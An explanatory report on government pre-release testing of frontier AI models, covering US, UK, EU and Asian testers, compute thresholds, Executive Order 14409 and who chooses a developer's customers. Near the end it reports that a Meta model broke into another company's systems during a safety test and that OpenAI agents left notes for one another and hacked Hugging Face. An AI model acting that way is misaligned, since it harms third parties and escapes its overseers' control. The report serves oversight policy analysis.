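# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, common standards, and the choice of a developer's customers

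## What government testing before release is

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but governments now test some of the most capable models too. In the United States, one tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

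Governments concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model can drop out of this category as developers build more capable ones. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as also building frontier models. US policy also uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", which Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026, defines as a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Some frontier models in the ordinary sense can therefore fall outside the order.

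### How a model reaches its users

A developer's own staff usually work with a model before its public release, so a test timed to that release comes too late to affect this earlier internal use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

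Many developers then choose a staged release, first to a small group and later to more users. Anthropic offered its cybersecurity model Mythos to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). At general release, anyone with an account can use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines.

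How a model is released determines what its developer can fix afterwards. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, close suspicious accounts or tighten the safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks, that stop it from giving dangerous help. Copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation whatever the developer does, and users can remove many of the safeguards by further training. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models. Yet the White House left open models out of its 2026 testing framework, according to people who described the unpublished text for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

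### Why a government might want to look first

A developer has good commercial reasons to find out whether a model works for its paying customers, but weaker reasons to look for harm to everyone else. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, even if they have never dealt with the developer. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defined "dual-use foundation models" in terms of harms of this type. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer sold it with safeguards, since safeguards can fail.

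Some risks cannot be tested before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), as quoted by the Center for American Progress, separates misuse by people, malfunctions of the systems themselves, and systemic risks from wide deployment, such as mass job displacement. Testers can look for misuse and some malfunctions in a laboratory, but job losses across an economy appear only once millions of people have the product. Cyber misuse is comparatively easy to study in advance, and there was substantial evidence of the capability before 2026. In 2025 an AI agent finished ahead of about 95% of the teams in a leading cybersecurity contest, according to AAP's press release for the same report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

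Governments also hold information that developers lack. Intelligence agencies know which weaknesses foreign services exploit, and weapons laboratories know which technical details matter. A company has no lawful access to the secrets it would need to check whether its model could help someone build a nuclear device. For this reason Biden directed the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for judging whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and Trump's order provides for a classified process to assess cyber capabilities. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, because secrecy leaves no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake.

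A model that can find software flaws can help both attackers and the software's owners, but the owners need longer to act. They have to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine, whereas an attacker needs only one machine that was missed. Testing before release could offset part of that disadvantage by giving defenders a few weeks' head start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that early government testing may reveal vulnerabilities sooner. It also warns that the testing could fail in its purpose if developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. Model details and threat data gathered in federal systems could also attract attackers.

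A head start also helps little if attackers already have a comparable model. The security expert Alex Stamos made this objection in June 2026 about Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the company had taken offline after a government directive. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon and found no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, don't also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). His objection to this one model is, if anything, a reason to test more carefully, because only a comparison with models already available can establish how much danger a new one adds.

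### Measuring, setting rules and choosing customers

Much of the argument about government testing treats three different acts as one. To see the differences, suppose a developer has built a model called Heron that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Alder Creek, a rural hospital with 40 beds and one computer technician, wants to buy access to check its own systems.

Government testers begin by building 50 imitation hospital networks and asking Heron to break into them. In a plain trial, the model breaks into 6. The testers then give it specialist tools, improve their prompts and allow repeated attempts, and it breaks into 21. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and two honest teams can report very different figures for the same model if one does more of it. The result is a finding about Heron under stated conditions, and it does not oblige anyone to act.

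Next, the government sets a rule. Any developer whose model breaks into more than 15 of the 50 networks must verify its customers' identities before it switches on the model's security functions for them. Any hospital may use those functions if it names a responsible officer and keeps a log of use. This rule is a standard, which is a general requirement or test method that applies to every developer, or every customer, in the same position. Alder Creek can read the rule, name its technician as the responsible officer, keep the log and qualify. A rival developer with an equally capable model must make the same checks.

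Suppose instead that an official sends the developer a list of 30 organisations that may use Heron. The list includes a large city hospital but not Alder Creek. The official has made an access decision, which is a decision about whether a named person or organisation may use a model.

The measurement alone cannot justify that choice. Heron broke into 21 of 50 networks whichever hospital buys it, so a reason for preferring one hospital has to come from facts about the hospitals. The official may have such facts. For example, an intelligence agency may have learned that a criminal group is already inside Alder Creek's network and would gain the use of Heron along with the hospital, and publishing that reason might warn the group. A general rule could easily miss a case like this, which is the best argument for leaving officials some discretion. But if nobody gives Alder Creek a reason, it cannot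 correct the fault or tell a security judgement from a favour to somebody else. The Center for American Progress describes an extreme political hypothetical in which an administration secretly gives early access to one party's national committee before an election and withholds it from the other's.

Developers also decide who gets access when they pick the first customers for a staged release. A hospital that one company turns away can try a competitor, but an official who approves the customers of every leading developer can deny the hospital access to all of their models.

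Under a preclearance rule, nobody may release a product until a government has approved it, as with new medicines. Such a system could rest entirely on published standards and leave the choice of customers to the seller. Trump disclaimed any intention of creating one. The relevant section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* includes a clause stating that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section nonetheless provides for a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need. A government can also use such a benchmark without requiring approval for release.

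The order provides for measurement and for officials and developers to select "trusted partners" together. These organisations get a covered model before its wider release, but the order gives no general rule for choosing them. Rural hospitals are among the critical infrastructure operators that Trump wanted to reach with better security tools, so a real hospital like Alder Creek might hope to be chosen. The Federation of American Scientists found no established criteria for the choice and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, publish some based on what an organisation does.

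### From voluntary agreements to the present

Government testing began as a matter of promises, and most of it still has no statute behind it in the United States. The main steps were these:

- July 2023: Seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden White House internal and external security testing of their systems before release.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made it federal policy to test AI systems and reduce their risks before use.
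- August 2024: NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release.
- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinded Biden's order on returning to office.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos and warned that it was adept at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it.
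- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both offline.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, and Anthropic got permission to return Mythos 5 to a small group, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.
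- 3 August 2026: The White House announced that its voluntary testing framework was complete but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*.
- 11 October 2026: The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request that US developers not share unreleased models with AISI, a change covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
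- 3 December 2026: The White House published dates by which the six companies had agreed to hire external auditors and adopt internal controls, still voluntarily, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
- 4 December 2026: Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills before Congress that would establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

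### The central question

Americans disagree about whether their government has gone beyond testing models and setting standards to running companies' sales. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that a nominally voluntary programme became involuntary preapproval within weeks. OpenAI complied with the June restrictions but objected to them as a long-term default.

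Not all the critics want a weaker state. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects to suspension "under criteria the public has never seen" and looks to legislation for a remedy. Their complaint is largely about who decides, on what published grounds, and with what chance of appeal.

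A test would be of little use to the public if it could never influence a release. Officials who find a serious danger will want to warn the developer, and if the warning is not enough, they may ask for stronger safeguards, a delay, or a smaller first group of users. Eventually they may want to choose those users themselves. Each request can look like only slightly more than the last, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may find any of them hard to refuse.

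## The public bodies that test models

Governments cannot buy an unreleased AI model, so to test one they need either the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to grant access. American and British testers rely on consent. The European Union has such a law, but developers there can release a model without waiting for an official test.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

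The Biden administration set up the Commerce Department's testing office as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the department turned it into CAISI and kept it inside NIST. Its latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which follows the vocabulary of an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order.

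CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It focuses on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and it checks foreign models for hidden back doors. Because it also represents the United States against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome, it has to both evaluate American companies and defend their interests abroad.

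Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law. Neither developers nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A commerce secretary can also rewrite the office's mandate without asking Congress, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

The office gets unreleased models through memoranda of understanding, written statements of intent that neither side can normally enforce in court. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the first two agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. The Commerce Department removed the account of the three new agreements from its website the same month without explanation.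 Any of the five companies could withdraw, but they would probably hesitate to offend the department that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer estimates that the office has about $15 million available in 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

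Some members of Congress want to close the gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a Great American AI Act that would authorise $100 million, but most Democrats found its limits on state AI laws too broad, and the draft stalled. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million, the ceiling House appropriators had set. It would also commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, since a department whose main mission is economic growth may be reluctant to accept findings that a profitable product is dangerous.

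CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head, according to Quartz (2026). Raman had joined NIST in June, and in November he still held both jobs.

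In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its story. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter that his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that other researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps American businesses avoid them.

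CAISI had still not resumed the reports by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The public therefore cannot read what it found in the newest American models. The pause does not seem to have covered everything, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai on 16 June. CAISI has also issued a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 2027.

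### The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director

Executive Order 14409 assigns the most sensitive testing to other agencies. It directs the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop its classified process for assessing cyber capabilities. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. Congress created CISA, a civilian agency, in 2018 to help federal offices and the operators of services such as power and water defend their systems. The Treasury leads the government's work on bank security.

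Accounts differ on who sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. Budd's letter describes this as a joint task for the three agencies, whereas the Federation of American Scientists says the NSA director sets it. Budd adds that the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could learn that its model is covered without seeing the assessment behind the decision.

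CISA may struggle to do its part. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute likewise told Axios that the government had sidelined and underfunded both CISA and CAISI.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from an office in the White House. The office does not test models itself, but in 2026 it asked developers to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, and Cairncross gained a role in running CAISI.

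### Whether CAISI is losing its independence

Formally, CAISI answers through NIST to the commerce secretary. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to manage it with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Budd sent his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men.

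Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News, which carried the story, reported that critics fear political appointees will interfere with judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or tone down findings that would embarrass the industry. Others expect an office closer to the president to gain prominence and perhaps money.

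The second group can point to what happened in June. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An independent tester is of limited use if decision-makers ignore its findings. The British institute has done better partly because of its connections. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

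However, CAISI had little independence to give up. The White House removed Burns while the office still formally answered to the Commerce Department, and the instruction to stop publishing came about two months after Lutnick's invitation. No statute protects CAISI's director or requires it to publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone has softened a result. The hoped-for benefits had not arrived by November either, when the annual allocation was still $10 million and the office still had no permanent director. The critics have the stronger argument so far, though they would have to reconsider if CAISI resumed its reports or the White House asked Congress for a much larger budget.

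### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government created AISI in 2023 as part of what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it answers to that department's ministers. No Act of Parliament established it. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model or stop a release, so it too depends on agreements with the companies.

AISI has far more funding than CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes the American loan in CAISI's funding. Both imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, which is close to what the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs.

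AISI publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Developers also publish some of its findings in the documents they issue with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. This suggests that AISI found more, but developers choose what to include, and CAISI may have shared its findings privately. CAISI has found flaws before. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made as a result of its work with AISI, according to NIST (2025).

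AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their networks, and supplies evidence to regulators that, unlike AISI, have legal powers. It also has close ties to the intelligence services. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director.

### The American request to test first

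On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Their sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request came from the National Cyber Director's office, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

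The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous if stolen, and each extra organisation that holds it gives thieves another target. The official also told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had contributed findings on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable only months earlier, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American testers had previously finished in time for the British to test the models afterwards.

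The request reduced AISI's access in at least one case. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The effect on OpenAI's models is less clear because the company declined to comment.

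Such a delay could also harm Americans. If AISI receives a model only after its release, people are already using a product with weaknesses that AISI might have found. CAISI could in principle find them instead, but it has only a fraction of AISI's funding.

The Straits Times reported that American developers may again give AISI early access without defying their own government, since the administration dropped the request in October. No law requires them to, and AISI's work still depends on the goodwill of companies, most of them foreign, and on the US government's tolerance.

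### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, established its AI Office by a decision of January 2024. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. It has no separate legal personality, and its staff answer to the Commission. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. Many of them work on tasks other than testing, such as promoting the use of AI in European industry, so the figure is not directly comparable with the staff numbers of a testing institute.

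The EU's AI Office differs from the other bodies in that its access to models comes from legislation, the AI Act. The Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and the Commission can require access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers that do not comply with such demands from August 2026.

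Legal access to models is of little use without people who can test them. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the office assess dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The office's best-known publications are guidelines and a code of practice for developers, rather than reports on individual models. The office also lacks the political distance from government that some critics want for CAISI, because the Commission both enforces the Act and tries to build up a European AI industry.

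### Asia and the international network

Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Several ministries help direct the institute. It has mainly written guides, including ones on evaluating AI systems and on "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily.

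South Korea placed its institute in a state-funded research centre, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, in November 2024. The safety institute has a firmer legal footing than its American and British counterparts because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for one. Singapore gave the role to Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which had started with S$50 million of public money. The centre is strongest in research on testing methods and has no regulatory powers.

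China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and a government think tank, and represents Chinese AI safety work internationally. Its members run their own tests. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires many public AI services to complete a filing process before launch.

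Many of these bodies meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It held its first full meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The new name suits the network because it has no authority over developers and publishes material on method, such as a list of key practices and open questions that NIST announced.

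| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to models | Answers to | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department decision, no statute | $10 million a year plus a loan; under a third of AISI's staff | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Commerce secretary through NIST; informally the White House | Guidance and some assessments of Chinese models; model reports on pause since June 2026 |
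| NSA, CISA and Treasury (US) | Executive Order 14409 for this task | Part of much larger agencies | Voluntary | The president, through each agency's head | Classified process; the NSA director decides what to share |
| AISI (UK) | Government decision, no statute | Roughly $80–90 million a year; over three times CAISI's staff | Voluntary agreements | Science and technology ministers | Research and software; developers print some findings |
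| AI Office (EU) | Commission decision and the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025, many on other work | Legal power to demand it | European Commission | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Government decision | Part of a public agency | Voluntary | Several ministries | Guides to evaluation and red teaming |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | AI Basic Act | Part of a state-funded research centre | Mainly cooperation with companies | Science ministry, through its host | Research and guidance |
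| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | Government designation | S$50 million at its start | Cooperation with companies | Its university and public funders | Research on testing |
| AI Safety and Development Association (China) | Association of existing institutions | Members' own resources | Members' own arrangements | Member institutions | Members' research |

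## Which models are tested and how they are handed over

No testing office can examine every model, so legislators and officials must choose which to test. They can base the choice on how much computation was used to train a model, how it performs in tests, how large its developer is, or an official's decision to designate it. Most current rules combine at least two of these.

### The thresholds in law

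The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used a total of more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can lift the presumption if it agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or its number of business users.

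California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and also considers company size. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. A smaller company with an equally large model has lighter duties, mainly publishing a basic report on the model and notifying the state of serious incidents.

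New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that adopted California's thresholds, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

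The amendment matters most for a company that has raised a lot of money and sold little. Suppose a start-up with no revenue spends $400 million of its investors' money on computing for one frontier model. New York's first version would have treated it as a large developer, because the test was then more than $100 million spent on training such models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law does not, because the start-up has no revenue, however capable its model is. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of companies with additional obligations. Revenue is easy to check and gives some idea of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. California's legislators accepted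 in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Neither state makes developers submit to a government test before release. SB 53 only requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. Under the law, transferring a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as "deployment", so a developer can give a model to CAISI without triggering the reports required at release.

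| Rule | Models covered | Company size | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designated by the Commission | No minimum | The developer, then the Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer |
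| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | No minimum | The NSA director |

### Counting the computation

A developer can estimate its training computation with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. To predict the next token, the model multiplies by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

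Take a model with 2 × 10¹¹ (200 billion) active parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ (15 trillion) training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would be well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. Even if it were trained on five times as much text, it would not reach that threshold.

Legislators like this measure because a developer can work it out before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can also check the figure roughly against the developer's chips and electricity use. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, by January 2027 and every year after that, SB 53 requires it to consider both whether developers can tell early if a model is covered and whether outsiders can verify this.

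A model's capability can rise much faster than the computation used to train it. After the main training, developers usually put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. Suppose the model above writes 10¹² tokens of attempts. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter to write and six to learn from, so this stage needs 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That adds only 9% to the total, yet it could turn the model from a mediocre programmer into a very good one. SB 53 counts this later training, but a 9% increase will rarely push a model past the law's threshold.

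If a different company does the later training, it may have no duties at all. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, the full 10²⁶ operations itself, so a company that improves somebody else's open-weight model with little computation falls outside the law. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For the model above, that threshold would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations, almost four times what the reinforcement learning needed.

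Distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation. New York's original text covered distilled models with computing costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq, but the final definition, as Wiley gives it, has no such clause.

The count excludes computation done when the model is used. The model above needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. A user who lets it reason for 100,000 tokens, and repeats the attempt 100 times, uses 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is less than a four-millionth of the training total, but it may be enough to solve a problem that the model cannot solve in a single short answer. Elicitation alone raised the imaginary model Heron's successful break-ins from 6 to 21, with no change in its training computation. A compute threshold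 is a reasonable way to decide which developers must run tests, but it does little to identify which models are dangerous.

### Designation under Executive Order 14409

The American order goes by measured capability instead. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a procedure with these steps:

1. The Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a threshold for "covered frontier models".
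2. A developer asks the government whether a model that it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department as appropriate.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
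5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Accounts of who sets the threshold differ because the White House text is ambiguous. Under it, the three agencies must "determine the threshold", but the NSA director is responsible for "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists, which objects to one official doing both, proposes that the Defense Department bring in assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days but give a developer some assurance that someone outside the NSA had checked the result.

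The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, because the threshold is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet it. A company might have to volunteer for the process just to find out whether it applies. The agencies have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a published benchmark would show attackers which capabilities worry the government and let developers train for the test. But the agencies could publish examples of models above and below the threshold without revealing any questions.

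The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the first trusted partners get the model. If the government receives Heron on 1 March, partners can have it by 31 March, but the order does not limit how long everyone else waits after that. Axios reported that a draft from May called for at least 90 days before public release. The period in the final order is much shorter, but the two are not directly comparable because the draft's ended at public release and the final order's ends at release to trusted partners.

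### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House has kept the resulting framework private, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about briefings for companies on 4 August. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies share the review. Companies should submit versions as close as possible to the one they intend to release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses them.

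It is not obvious whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the limit to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would partly address the risks of internal use. But the restriction would last at most 30 days and would begin after the staff had already worked with the model for months. It could also hinder repairs, since engineers need to use the model to fix its flaws.

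Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes the capability test more narrowly, as one based on performance in cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. The people Ramkumar spoke to expected the test to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also warned that a developer and the White House could disagree about which models are state of the art.

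A definition based on the state of the art keeps the number of models manageable for a small group of testers. Its more basic weakness is that a model does not become safer when a competitor overtakes it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became an example in the week of the briefings. Nolan recounts that a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access during a safety test, and that it broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes there. A fixed threshold for hacking ability, which the executive order seems to envisage, would deal with this problem better than a ranking of the leading companies.

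### Early or late, with safeguards or without

The preference for nearly finished versions is sound because later training can change a model so much that results from an early version no longer apply, and only a late version has the safeguards that customers will encounter. But by that stage the developer has announced release dates and reserved computers, so acting on a serious finding will be expensive.

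Late testing can also miss harm that occurs during development. OpenAI traced its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. Two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell (2026) cites in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this. The order would allow an earlier start, because it lets developers ask about models still under development. It would be sensible to test raw capability partway through training, then run a shorter check on the finished product.

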